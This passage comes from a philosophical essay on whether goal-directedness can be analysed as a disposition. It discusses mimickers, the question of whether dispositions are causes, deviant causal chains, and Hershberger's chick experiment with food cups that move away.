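Lewis's own reply to mimickers is that an object shows its fragility only when it breaks by a direct and standard process, which doesn't include an angry bystander. This helps less with the bird, because its attacks usually wound the prey and no outsider is involved.

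Tugby treats Scheffler's cream as another mimicker. The cat would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared, so it behaves as if its goal were cream. But the comparison with the dish is imperfect, because the dish isn't fragile, whereas the cat really is disposed to drink cream. It is just not crouching *in order to* get cream. We could have a perfect definition of dispositions, use it to list everything the cat is disposed to pursue, and still not know which of these things the crouching is for.

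The missing information seems to concern what the crouching depends on. Suppose one cat is waiting for a mouse, and another is waiting at the same spot because its owner usually puts a bowl of cream there.

| If… | Cat waiting for a mouse | Cat waiting for cream |
|---|---|---|
| a mouse came out | catches it | catches it |
| a bowl of cream appeared | drinks it | drinks it |
| the smell of mice moved to another hole | moves to that hole | stays |
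| the owner began leaving the cream in the hall | stays | moves to the hall |

The definitions so far have used only counterfactuals like those in the top two rows, which are the same for both cats. The bottom two rows apply Fulda's counterfactual about what a system would do if its goal required something else, and these differ between the cats. This improves a behavioural account but isn't a complete solution, because the mouse-hunting cat might decide it would rather have cream and follow the bowl into the hall, which would be the problem of the salmon again. The table also doesn't distinguish the goal of catching a mouse from that of catching anything that smells like one.

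### Unless something gets in the way

Andrew Woodfield suggested that someone like Braithwaite might deal with all such interference at once by saying that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. This covers the plastic, and we could count the salmon as an obstacle too.

Tugby objects that we can't say what an obstacle is. A list of obstacles would have no end. If we instead define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, the condition requires only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivially true. It is also true of a sleeping cat, and even of a brick, if being a brick counts as something that would stop it. So we could not use the condition to determine what has a goal, or which goal it has.

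Some writers refer to "ideal" or "ordinary" conditions instead of obstacles. Tugby tests this idea on another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Suppose that it is freezing outside, and that if someone opened the door the dog would feel the cold and stay in. The only reason to say that these conditions aren't ideal seems to be that they would change the dog's goal, so we need to know the goal before we can say which conditions are ideal. Referring to "ordinary" conditions doesn't solve the problem either. We can find out how often it freezes without knowing the dog's goal, but freezing weather is ordinary in Siberia, and a dog there can want to get out too.

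David Manley and Ryan Wasserman do without such provisos. On their formula, which Tugby quotes, something is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M "in a suitable proportion of C-cases". Rare interference therefore doesn't rule out a disposition. If a mouse could appear in a hundred ways, and the owner would be there with salmon in only one of them, the cat can still catch the mouse in plenty of the others. The formula also allows dispositions to come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another because it would break in more cases, and the same could be true of goals if they come in degrees.

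This is better than Woodfield's proviso, because we can at least try to estimate the proportion. But we still have to decide what proportion is suitable. Tugby mentions that Barbara Vetter has worried about triviality here too. The formula would be uninformative if "suitable" just meant "high enough for the thing to have the disposition".

The formula is also a poor way to choose between possible goals. Suppose the cat would catch a mouse in 30 of the hundred cases in which one appeared, and would drink the cream in 95 of the hundred cases in which a bowl appeared. Any threshold low enough to count catching a mouse as the cat's goal would also count drinking cream. Choosing the outcome with the highest proportion would give the wrong answer, because cream is easier to get, and this method would generally favour easy goals over hard ones. The torpedo that overcorrects would hardly ever hit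 its target, so the formula would provide almost no grounds for saying that it was trying to.

Philosophers are still trying to define dispositions. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no account based on conditionals yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and proposes one based on networks of causes and probabilities. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses equations that describe how the variables in a causal system depend on one another, and argues that they can deal with mimickers, degrees and several other problems. So it is too early to conclude that reduction is impossible, and Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that it is. But even a successful definition of dispositions would not solve the problem of the cat that is disposed to pursue both mice and cream.

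### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby also asks what *makes* the counterfactuals about the cat true. A reductionist can answer that it is the state of the cat's brain, which scientists can describe without mentioning goals. This seems right but incomplete, because the brain is in many states at once and we would have to say which of them matter. Tugby suspects that the answer will mention the cat's goal. If so, the counterfactuals depend on the goal, as realists hold, and the reductionist is wrong to explain the goal in terms of the counterfactuals.

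Martin drew a similar conclusion about dispositions and treated them as irreducible. Lewis thought this was an overreaction. If one simple definition fails, he said, we should try a slightly less simple one before adopting a new theory of properties, causes and laws. Tugby thinks the later definitions have done badly enough to justify looking at Martin's alternative.

On Tugby's dispositional account, goal-directedness is a power of a complex system, and this power has a plastic and persistent modal profile. A system can therefore have a goal it never reaches. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it always stays dry, and a cat can have the power to catch a mouse even if no mouse comes. The goal is whatever the power is a power to do. Counterfactuals are still evidence for the power, but they don't constitute it, so a fink or an antidote can make one of them false without removing the goal.

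Tugby describes several ways of understanding how a power can be *for* something. George Molnar compared powers with thoughts. A person can think about a unicorn although none exist, and salt can likewise be directed towards dissolving even if it never dissolves. Molnar had to accept that even electrons have states of this kind. Tugby doubts this, pointing out that a thought can be about something without helping to produce it, whereas a power works towards its effect. Bird and Tugby have treated directedness as a relation between properties, so we could draw powers as points on a graph, with arrows to the properties they are powers to produce.

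Kroll takes directedness as basic. On this view, as Tugby explains in *Teleology*, to be disposed to M when C just is to be in a state directed at the end that one Ms when C. When something activates the disposition, either M happens at once or a process directed at M begins. If that process were not interrupted, M would come about.

"Without interruption" sounds a lot like Woodfield's "no obstacles". Kroll can use the phrase more safely because he isn't trying to define directedness in other terms, so circularity does no harm. But the phrase doesn't help us find out what a process is directed at, because we need to know the end before we can say what would count as an interruption.

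Tugby reports Manley and Wasserman's complaint that this theory names the problem without solving it, because we understand Kroll's directedness no better than we understand dispositions. David Armstrong had objected earlier that an unmanifested disposition would have to point to something that does not exist. Tugby replies by distinguishing types from particular events. The waiting cat has no particular catch to be directed towards, but it can be directed towards catching a mouse in general. Following Plato, he holds that such types exist even if they never have an instance.

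This may explain how a power can be for something that never happens, but it doesn't explain why the crouching is for a mouse rather than cream. Catching a mouse and drinking cream are both types, and the cat has a power for each. Tugby discusses a similar case, a benevolent doctor with the skills both to heal people and to murder them. He says her immediate power is to heal, and she would have an immediate power to murder only if her character changed radically. But the cat would not have to change much to drink some cream. The realist could give a better answer using Tugby's distinction between *latent* and *active* goal-directedness, which he illustrates with a missile before and after launch. On this answer, the cat's power to catch mice is active and its power to drink cream is latent. Scheffler's question then becomes which power the crouching activates, and the crouching is compatible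 with either.

A realist could reply that this is only a question about how we find out. In defending Mayr against Nagel, Okasha similarly distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how we can tell that it is. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a theory of goals to provide a test for them. But realism was supposed to explain what fixes the goal when behaviour does not. If its only explanation is that the active power fixes the goal, and that the active power is the one directed at the goal, we have learned very little.

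Impossible goals are also difficult for the theory. In another of Ehring's examples, Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. He has the goal, but it seems wrong to say he has the power. Tugby suggests that a power might be directed at a type that the laws of nature prevent from ever having an instance. He is less sure about someone who tries to prove a false mathematical conjecture, where even the type may not exist. He allows that intentional action may involve a different kind of goal-directedness, which would make the theory less unified.

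### Representing the mouse

Smith can at least *think* of travelling faster than light. This suggests that an inner representation fixes the goal. If so, the cat is after a mouse because something in its brain represents catching one. The philosopher Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that a system with negative feedback compares its current state with a representation of the goal, and needs no signals from the goal itself. The position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, even if the boiler is too weak to reach it. Similarly, a salmon could carry a representation of a stream that has dried up.

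Representing the goal is also Okasha's favoured candidate for what goal-directed systems share. He points out that people often pursue a goal only briefly, and may give up when one means fails. We still count what they did as goal-directed, so persistence can't be the reason, and a better one is that they had the goal in mind. He doesn't require the representation to be conscious, since cognitive scientists already explain a lot of behaviour by representations that the animal or person is not aware of.

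But the proposal seems unlikely to cover everything that people have called goal-directed. To apply it to a tadpole's development into a frog, we would have to say that the tadpole's genes represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that brains represent things. Tugby finds it hard to believe that even a thermostat literally represents anything. He also doubts that a reductionist can use the proposal, because being *about* something that may not exist may itself be a purposive notion.

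Representing something also doesn't make it a goal. The cat may represent cream too, and the neighbour's dog, which it hopes to avoid. In a thermostat, the dial represents 20°C and the thermometer represents 17°C. Only the dial gives the goal, because the boiler comes on when the room is colder than the dial setting and goes off when it is warmer. If we rewired the thermostat so that the boiler came on when the room was too warm, the dial would still read 20°C, but the system would no longer maintain that temperature.

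So a representation seems to count as a representation of a *goal* because of how it controls behaviour. Describing this control again requires counterfactuals, such as what the system would do if the room were colder or if someone turned the dial. These are more specific than the counterfactuals about the mouse, because they concern a particular part of the system and what depends on it. A researcher who found the state that keeps the cat at the hole could change it and see whether the cat went to look for cream.

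## A fragile glass: whether dispositional explanations are causal

A brain state that keeps a cat at a mousehole would seem to be a cause of its crouching. But a dispositional account explains the crouching by what the cat is disposed to do, and philosophers disagree about whether dispositions cause anything. They have mostly argued about simpler cases. Suppose a stone hits a glass at ten o'clock and the glass breaks. We can say that it broke because the stone hit it, or because it was fragile. But the glass had been fragile for years, so its fragility can't explain why it broke at ten, and it is not obvious what it does explain.

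In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle answered that we use "explain" in two senses. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, says Ryle thought that mentioning the stone reports the cause, while calling the glass brittle states something like a law, roughly that it would break if anything struck it hard. Ryle called such statements "inference tickets". This one lets you predict that a stone would break the glass, infer from the fragments that something struck it, and protect it by keeping stones away. But on Ryle's view the ticket doesn't report any further fact about the glass, such as a hidden state that helped the stone break it.

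Ryle took the same view of bacteria and diseases. Bacteriologists find causal connections between them, but he thought this only meant establishing laws that link the two, not finding a third thing that connects them. This is true of laws, but it is a less convincing model for brittleness. Having established the law, a bacteriologist can go on to find the toxin that does the damage, and a materials scientist can likewise find the structure that makes a glass brittle. Philosophers call this structure the *categorical base* of the disposition. David Armstrong complained that Ryle had ignored it, and said we can't call something brittle without implying that it has such a base. Alvarez thinks this goes too far. Philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has a base, so the word "brittle" can hardly imply one by itself.

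Donald Davidson, who in 1963 persuaded many philosophers that people's reasons cause their actions, pointed out that we often explain events by conditions that were there all along, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Alvarez notes that Davidson and Ryle were closer than this suggests. Both thought that only events are causes in the strict sense, and accepted that some event sets off the collapse. They disagreed about whether a disposition is a state that contributes to the effect alongside the triggering event.

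Kistler, in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, uses a copper wire to show that lasting properties can contribute to an effect. The current depends on the voltage and the wire's resistance. At 12 volts, a wire with a resistance of 4 ohms carries 3 amperes and one with a resistance of 6 ohms carries 2. The resistance may stay the same for years, but it still helps to determine the current. So the fact that fragility lasts is no reason to deny that it causes anything.

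### Molière's opium

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a student says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep. If "fragile" means only "apt to break when struck", saying that a glass broke because it was fragile seems equally empty.

Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, points out that the joke depends on the question. The student is asked to explain why opium has this power, and only repeats in Latin that it does. But if someone asks why Jones fell asleep at dinner, "he had taken something that makes people sleepy" is a respectable answer, because he might have fallen asleep from boredom instead.

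Saying that a glass was fragile is informative about a particular breaking in the same way. If a glass breaks when someone sets it down on a table, we learn from "It was fragile" that an ordinary blow broke an unusually delicate glass, since a sturdier one would have survived. Kistler adds that the explanation locates the cause in the glass rather than in its surroundings. A sturdy glass would also break if it fell on a landmine, but not because it was fragile. We learn something about how the glass broke too, because an explosive glass would break differently.

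A stricter version of the objection is that causes and effects are supposed to be only contingently connected, whereas it seems true by definition that a fragile glass breaks when something strikes it. Kistler replies that the definition guarantees only that fragile things *generally* break in ordinary circumstances. This glass might have survived this blow, for example if there had been springs under the table top. So it is not true by definition that this glass broke because of its fragility, and the claim could be causal.

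But informative explanations are not always causal. John Hyman, a philosopher of action, defends dispositional explanations by comparing Molière's explanation with "Lead is poisonous because it is a neurotoxin", which he says is better because it excludes more alternatives. Schroeder agrees that it is better but denies that it is causal. Being a neurotoxin is one way of being poisonous, as being a barrister is one way of being a lawyer, so it doesn't cause lead to be poisonous.

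### An argument that dispositions do nothing

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, gave the best-known argument that dispositions have no effects. Applied to the glass, it goes as follows:

1. The glass's fragility has a causal base, which is a property of the glass that produces the breaking together with the blow. (They call this the Causal Thesis.)
2. The fragility is distinct from this base. (This is the Distinctness Thesis.)
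3. As far as the glass's own properties are concerned, the base is enough to cause the breaking.
4. The breaking does not have two separate causes of this kind, each sufficient and each at work.
5. So the fragility does not cause the breaking. (This is the Impotence Thesis.)

One argument for the Causal Thesis assumes that the world is deterministic. If a blow breaks a glass in such a world, some earlier condition must have been sufficient for the breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this condition might lie outside the glass, or in a long chain of past events. But we know that the atomic structure of ordinary glass is involved when it breaks, so it seems safe to assume that the condition lies at least partly in the glass. Some other dispositions, perhaps those of fundamental particles, may still have no further base.

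The case for the Distinctness Thesis is that things can be fragile for different reasons. A vase is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, some other things because of weak bonds between their molecules, and a house of cards because its larger parts are unstable. If fragility were the same property as the vase's atomic structure, a house of cards would need that structure to be fragile.

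As for step 4, suppose you throw a stone at a window and it hits just before my football does. The football would have been enough to break the window, but only the stone broke it. Prior and her colleagues accept that an event can have two sufficient conditions in this sense, but deny that both can be operative. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that events with two operative causes are common. Even if he is right, it would be odd if every fragile thing that broke had two such causes simply because it was fragile.

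The same argument applies to dispositions other than fragility. Suppose that some state of a cat's brain is the base of its disposition to catch mice. The argument then implies that the brain state, and not the disposition, moves the cat's muscles. A dispositional account of goal-directedness could still correctly describe what the cat is disposed to do, but the disposition would not be among the causes of its behaviour.

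### What is left for fragility to do

Armstrong would reject the Distinctness Thesis. He thought that brittleness is a certain microscopic structure, just as genes are stretches of DNA, and that the word "brittleness" picks out that structure by its effects. If so, brittleness causes whatever the structure causes. The difficulty is that the house of cards is also fragile but has a different structure. Stephen Mumford therefore identifies only particular instances of fragility with structures, so this vase's fragility is its atomic structure, and the fragility of the house of cards is something else.

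Vicente (2004), in *The role of dispositions in explanations*, describes a problem for this version. We can still ask whether the instance has its effects in virtue of being an instance of fragility or in virtue of being an instance of an atomic structure. Similarly, if the mayor of a town is also its best swimmer and wins a swimming race, the mayor does not win in virtue of being mayor.

Jackson later worked out a different answer with Philip Pettit, which accepts that the base does all the causing. A computer program ensures that the machine goes through some electronic process that gives the right result, although the program itself doesn't move any electrons. On their model of *programme explanation*, fragility similarly ensures that the glass has some property that will produce a break when something knocks it. We can therefore explain the breaking by the fragility without knowing what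 that property is, and the explanation is about causes even though the fragility isn't one of them.

Vicente takes this model to imply that we could in principle do without dispositional explanations, since a full account of the base would contain the same information and more. This seems doubtful, because an account of one vase's atoms leaves out the fact that a vase with weak molecular bonds would have broken too. We can learn this from the fact that fragility was enough. The model also suits goals quite well, because cheetahs and white blood cells can share a disposition to do what is required to catch a target.

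Other philosophers deny that dispositions have a non-dispositional base that could be the real cause. Tugby (2010), in *Pandispositionalism*, examines the view that *all* natural properties are irreducibly powers. On this view, the structure of the glass itself consists of powers, such as the power of its atoms to bond with one another, so if powers cause nothing, then nothing causes anything. This is a good answer to the general claim that dispositions have no effects. But it doesn't obviously show that the fragility of the whole glass is a cause, because the same argument could be repeated with the powers of the atoms as the real cause.

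Kistler thinks that "dispositional" and "categorical" are two ways of describing properties rather than two kinds of property. For example, we can describe the same property of a gas as its temperature or as its disposition to have a certain pressure in a certain volume. He also denies that only microscopic properties can be causes. If he is right, a property of the whole glass can help cause it to break, even if we describe that property as a disposition.

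We could also set the metaphysics aside and test fragility as we test other suspected causes, by varying it and seeing whether the breaking varies too. Suppose we give three vessels the same knock.

| Vessel | Structure | Fragile? | Result of the knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irregular atomic structure | Yes | Breaks |
| B | Weak bonds between molecules | Yes | Breaks |
| C | Toughened material | No | Survives |

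A and B are equally fragile and both break, even though their structures differ. C differs from them in fragility and does not break. So breaking correlates more closely with fragility than with any one structure.

A critic will point out that we changed the structure whenever we changed the fragility, so the structure alone may have made the difference. The same problem arises when we change a cheetah's goal by making it thirsty. We can't change the fragility and keep the structure the same, at least while the laws of nature stay the same. But if the test required this, no property that depends on a more basic one could pass it, including the temperature of a gas, which we can't change without changing how the molecules move.

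A more serious worry is that the test is too easy. Fragile vessels break more readily than tough ones roughly by definition, whereas we had to learn by experiment how resistance limits current. So passing the test is weaker evidence of causation for fragility than it would be for most causes.

In *Are dispositions causally relevant?* (2005), Jennifer McKitrick considers several accounts of causal relevance, including one based on counterfactual dependence, and concludes that dispositions are relevant on the most plausible ones. Something may be causally relevant without being a cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a tall man's height is relevant to his stooping in a low room but does not itself make him stoop. Whether a glass breaks seems to depend on its fragility in at least this weaker sense, and step 5 gives no good reason to deny it.

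### Desires as dispositions

Ryle also explained motives by dispositions. He said that when a man boasts from vanity, his boasting fits the law-like statement that whenever he sees a chance to win the admiration and envy of others, he does whatever he thinks will win them. This disposition is goal-directed, since what the man does depends on what he thinks will achieve his goal. Unlike brittleness, it has no single characteristic result. Ryle observed that Jane Austen had to show her heroine in a great many situations to convey her particular kind of pride.

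The usual objection is that someone who isn't vain can boast from vanity once. Alvarez agrees, and thinks Ryle confused motives with character traits. The boaster's motive is only what he was aiming at on that occasion. She compares this with Ryle's own example of a bird flying south because it is migrating. The migration is the same event as the flight, described more informatively, and not a separate event that causes it. So she thinks Ryle was right that explanations by motives are not causal, although his reason was wrong and there may be a causal explanation as well.

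Hyman disagrees. He proposed his view in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) and developed it in his book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, which Buckareff (2016) reviewed. Hyman thinks the dispute about reasons and causes has lasted so long because both sides accepted Hume's theory that causation is a law-governed relation between events. If dispositions can also be causal factors, and desires are dispositions, then a desire can help cause an action without being an event. And because a disposition is directed towards something, an explanation that cites a desire is "both causal and teleological".

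Each step of this is controversial. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) denies that desiring something must involve a disposition to act, because we can desire things that no action could help to bring about, such as having met Aristotle. But such desires leave no action to explain, so Hyman could set them aside.

Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, questions whether philosophers can infer that desires are causal conditions of what manifests them from their common assumption that dispositions are. She argues that desires differ in an important way from the dispositions of inanimate things. A glass can be fragile without ever showing it, but in a passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *Desires 2008* (2018), she claims that a person has a desire at a given time only if it has already shown itself in some way.

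Suppose a guest's desire to leave a party first shows itself when he gets up to go. On Alvarez's view, he didn't have this desire beforehand, so it wasn't already there to make him get up. In this respect, the desire would differ from the glass's fragility. But she doesn't restrict manifestations to physical actions. If the guest had already been thinking longingly of his bed, he would have had the desire before he got up, and it could have been a cause. So her claim rules out fewer cases than it first seems to.

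Alvarez sees a further difference between character traits and fragility. Someone who is inclined to run from danger can resist the inclination, and may even become braver by doing so, whereas a glass can't resist breaking. She allows that traits may still be causal conditions of what people do, but of a special kind, because the result is partly up to the person.

In a direct reply to Hyman, Schroeder denies that dispositions are ever causes or even "causal factors". When a storm blows down a fence, we add nothing by saying that the fence was such that a storm would blow it down, though we would add a cause by saying that it was rotten. Schroeder thinks many of the desires philosophers talk about are like the empty description of the fence. If I pass you the salt because you asked, your request explains what I did. The only evidence that I also had a "desire to oblige you" is that I passed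 the salt.

This is a strong objection to desires that we infer only from the action they are supposed to explain. It has less force against a goal-directed disposition that we can identify before the action. A falconer, for example, knows in advance that a hungry falcon will chase a lure. Schroeder himself accepts that an eagerness to please you that I noticed before you asked for the salt could have been a causal factor, though he counts this as a felt desire, not a disposition.

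He also denies that genuine, long-lasting dispositions explain anything causally. If we say that a man made a silly joke at a funeral because he is a flippant person, we have only said that he often does such things. Similarly, if we say that a vase broke because it was fragile, we have only said that it did what things like that tend to do. We would give a cause if we said that the vase was made of glass.

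Schroeder seems right that naming a tendency does not identify its cause, but an explanation can be causal without identifying the cause. When we say that the vase broke because it was fragile, and not because of a landmine, we say roughly where the cause was. He replies that we have no idea what the material base of a human trait like flippancy is. That is a limit on our knowledge, though. Doctors could rightly explain a patient's sleep by opium long before anyone had found the receptors it acts on.

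### The climber who lost his nerve

Davidson himself described the hardest case for causal theories of action. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. The desire causes the movement, and the movement brings about what he desires, but he doesn't loosen his hold *in order to* drop the man. The causal chain is deviant, like the one that led from a health hazard to the washing-up.

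Hyman replies that the same problem arises wherever we have to distinguish the manifestation of a disposition from a mere side effect. Suppose a man takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes and knocks himself out. The drug made him lose consciousness, but not in the way that sleeping drugs do. Likewise, the climber's movement was an effect of his desire but did not manifest it. Hyman adds that we can show that explanations by desires are causal without defining this difference, because a desire that works by a deviant route is still a cause.

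Schroeder accepts that an indirect cause is still a cause, but thinks this misses the issue, which is whether "because he wanted to" means something purely causal. The climber example shows that it must mean more than that the desire caused the movement. Hyman can answer that the extra element is manifestation, but then we need to understand manifestation, and the comparison with the driver helps less than it seems to. We can tell that the driver's unconsciousness came about in the wrong way because we know roughly how sleeping drugs work and that a blow to the head is different. But loosening his hold is exactly what a desire to be rid of the other man might dispose the climber to do.

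Davidson thought it was hopeless to spell out the "right way" for a desire to cause an action, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends him. Hyman also denies that we can reduce the right process to a particular sequence of events. Still, we can do a little better by asking what the climber would have done if his goal had required a different movement. Suppose the other man hangs from a clip that opens only when the climber squeezes it. A climber who meant to drop him would squeeze. The unnerved climber's hand would go slack as before, and the man would stay on the rope. So the unnerved climber's movement depends on his desire but doesn't vary with what would satisfy it.

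Hyman could therefore say that a movement manifests a desire only if the desire would have produced a different movement had one been needed. This condition excludes the climber, but it allows an example from Christopher Peacocke that Buckareff (2025) discusses in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. A neurophysiologist reads your intentions from your brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. If you had intended to squeeze, your hand would have squeezed. The movement varies with your goal as the condition requires, but many philosophers deny that it is your action, because it depends on what someone else decides.

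John Bishop thinks this remains true even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of always doing what you intend. Buckareff is more lenient, and compares a helper who has pledged to serve your goals to a prosthetic device that replaces damaged brain tissue. On his own powers-based account of intentional agency, the process has to start from an intention the agent formed in response to reasons, and the agent's own powers have to guide it until the agent has carried out the intention. When someone else's powers enter, as the neurophysiologist's do, it may become a different kind of process.

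This gives the right result for the climber, whose nerves took over from any guidance, and explains why it matters whose powers are at work. But it relies on the idea of an agent *guiding* a process to a goal, so it explains how goal-directed powers cause actions without defining them in other terms.

Schroeder would rather stop looking for the right causal route. If he buys a bicycle wanting to go on cycling tours, support the local shop and impress the neighbours, he can't observe which of these desires moved him or how. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that a person's reason is whatever they would sincerely give as their reason. This explains why we normally ask people for their reasons instead of investigating their brains. But people's answers aren't always frank, as Ryle noted about a man who leaves a well-paid post for a government job that may exempt him from military service.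 And cats and falcons can't give reasons at all, so the reasons they would give can't be what makes their behaviour goal-directed.

### A cause of the movement, or an explanation of the means

Whether citing a goal-directed disposition names a cause and whether it explains why the system used this means are separate questions. The climber's desire was a cause of his loosening his hold, but it doesn't explain the movement as a means, because he wasn't using the movement to achieve anything. If Walsh is right that goals explain without causing, we could also explain why a falcon turned left without naming a cause.

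Even when nothing deviant happens, the disposition alone doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A falcon disposed to do whatever a catch requires has the same disposition whether its prey goes left or right. To explain why it turned left, we have to add that a catch required a left turn. We don't need to add anything like this for the glass, because once we know about its fragility and the blow, there is no further question about what its breaking was for.

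Vicente has a good example of how these questions differ. A sleeping pill makes people sleep because of its chemical structure. To say that it does so because it can make people sleep would repeat Molière's joke. But if we ask why the pill is on the chemist's shelf, the right answer is that it can make people sleep. A pill with a different structure and the same power would do just as well, so the structure matters only because it gives the pill this power. Similarly, he says that hearts exist because they can pump, even though it is their structure that makes them pump.

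Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's argument seems to favour the disposition over its base in these cases. Vicente admits that a critic can revive the argument against the disposition by pointing out that orders and deliveries put the pill on the shelf. Each had its own local causes, which seem to leave the pill's power with no causal role. Vicente has no settled view of what sort of process the dispositional explanation describes if it isn't a causal one. But he thinks that without this explanation we would not understand why the orders and deliveries brought this pill and not something else.

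The chemist would stop ordering the pills if they stopped working. We can explain a falcon's left turn in a similar way only if the falcon would do something else when left turns no longer led to a catch. Finding a disposition that caused the turn does not show that the falcon would do so. The climber's desire, for instance, caused his hand to open, but it would have done so even if opening it had been no use.

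## Chicks and rats: experiments that change what the goal requires

We can test whether an animal would do something else if its goal required it by changing what the goal requires. The pilot who made the robot bird swerve made a mild change of this kind, since the falcons still had to fly towards their target to catch it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, made a much larger change by putting hungry chicks in a runway where they could reach their food only by walking away from it, as Lewis Carroll's Alice has to walk the other way to get anywhere behind the looking-glass.

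The runway was about 2.4 metres long and too narrow for a detour. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the food cup in whichever direction the chick went. For 20 of the 40 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick, and for the other 20 it moved half as far. If a chick walks a distance x towards the cup, and the cup moves k times as far, then:

new gap = old gap − x + kx = old gap − (1 − k)x

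Suppose the cup starts 20 centimetres away. When k is 0.5, a chick that walks 10 centimetres towards the cup narrows the gap to 15, and it will reach the cup after walking 40 in total. When k is 2, the same 10 centimetres widen the gap to 30. But if the chick instead starts by walking 20 centimetres away from the cup, the cup moves 40 centimetres in the same direction and reaches it.

Only the cup moved for half the chicks in each condition, while for the others the box that formed their entire visible surroundings moved with it, making four groups of ten. The chicks learned to eat from the cup at four days old, then had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute to reach the food in each trial. At the end, Hershberger switched the motor off and gave each chick ten trials with a stationary cup.

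| What moved | How far | Successful trials | Successful trials with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | Half as far as the chick | 99% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |

Half of the chicks in the last group never got beyond the nearest starting position, less than 8 centimetres from the cup, and averaged fewer than one success in ten daily trials. The more active ones chased the cup to the end of the runway, where a switch turned off the light. When Hershberger put them back, they chased it again, up to five times in one trial.

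This is a direct test of Fulda's first counterfactual, that the system would have done M* if its goal had required M*. It also comes close to holding other things equal. The chicks could walk in either direction, and they still wanted the food, since they had not eaten overnight and nearly always went straight to a cup that stayed still. It is less clear whether they could detect that they needed to walk away. A chick can't tell by looking at a cup that it will retreat, so the first few failures are weak evidence against the counterfactual. But after a hundred trials, most of the chicks still hadn't changed their behaviour as their goal required. Chicks whose cup moved only half as far as they did adjusted by walking twice the usual distance. So the counterfactual was true of chicks when they had to walk farther towards the food, but false of most of them when they had to walk away from it.

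### What the chicks' failure is evidence of

Hershberger thought that the failures *confirmed* that the chicks' behaviour was purposive. He was testing William Powers's theory that organisms carry out their intentions by negative feedback. On this theory, a chick chooses what it wants to see looming larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally makes that happen. If we reverse the effect of walking, the same loop drives the cup away. The chick is then like a torpedo with its rudder connected backwards, so *k* in the steering formula is negative and every correction makes the error bigger.

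The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson interpreted the result differently. They count an animal's behaviour as intentional only if it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. The chicks approached whether or not approaching brought them food, which suggests that they had no such belief. The two readings are compatible, because a chick could regulate its distance from the cup by feedback without understanding how its walking affects that distance.

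The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might have believed that approaching worked, because they got food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied by citing a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the signal once again led to food, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food *without* pecking should have weakened the belief, but it revived the pecking.

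This is a good reply, though it concerns a different species and a different task. Hershberger's chicks may have failed for more than one reason. When only the cup moved, nearly all of them learned at some point to walk to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the place where they and the cup would meet. Then they got worse, turning towards the cup too early, so that it moved away. Hershberger thinks they were torn between going to the tape and going to the cup.

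Chick No. 3, in the hardest group, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the wall with its head up, looking above the cup, until the tape was right in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head, it chased the cup away like the others. It had found a means that worked, but it hadn't learned to approach the cup by walking away from it.

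### Rats that swim, wade and turn

In 1930 the psychologist D. A. Macfarlane reported a change of means that caused animals much less trouble. His rats learned to swim through a flooded maze to get food. When he put in a floor so that they could wade instead, they still took the right route. They can't have learned just a series of muscle movements, because a rat uses its legs differently when it swims. But the route had the same turns as before, whereas Hershberger's chicks could still walk but had to go in the opposite direction.

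Psychologists of the time were divided over what rats learn in a maze. Clark Hull held that they learn to make certain responses to certain stimuli, while Edward Tolman held that they learn where things are and use this knowledge to get what they want. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiments meant to settle the question. The most useful one here uses a plus-shaped maze. A rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so it has to turn right at the centre. After some training, the experimenter starts it from the south arm.

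| What the rat learned | From the north | From the south |
|---|---|---|
| To go to the place where the food is | turns right, to the west arm | turns left, to the west arm |
| To turn right | turns right, to the west arm | turns right, to the east arm |

Goodman points out that the rats' behaviour looks the same during the original training runs from the north, whether they have learned to go to a place or to make a particular turn. Different counterfactuals are nevertheless true of the two kinds of rat. Tolman thought that going to a place came more naturally, but later work showed that either can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what the rat can see from the maze. Place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus, and turn learning mainly on the dorsolateral striatum.

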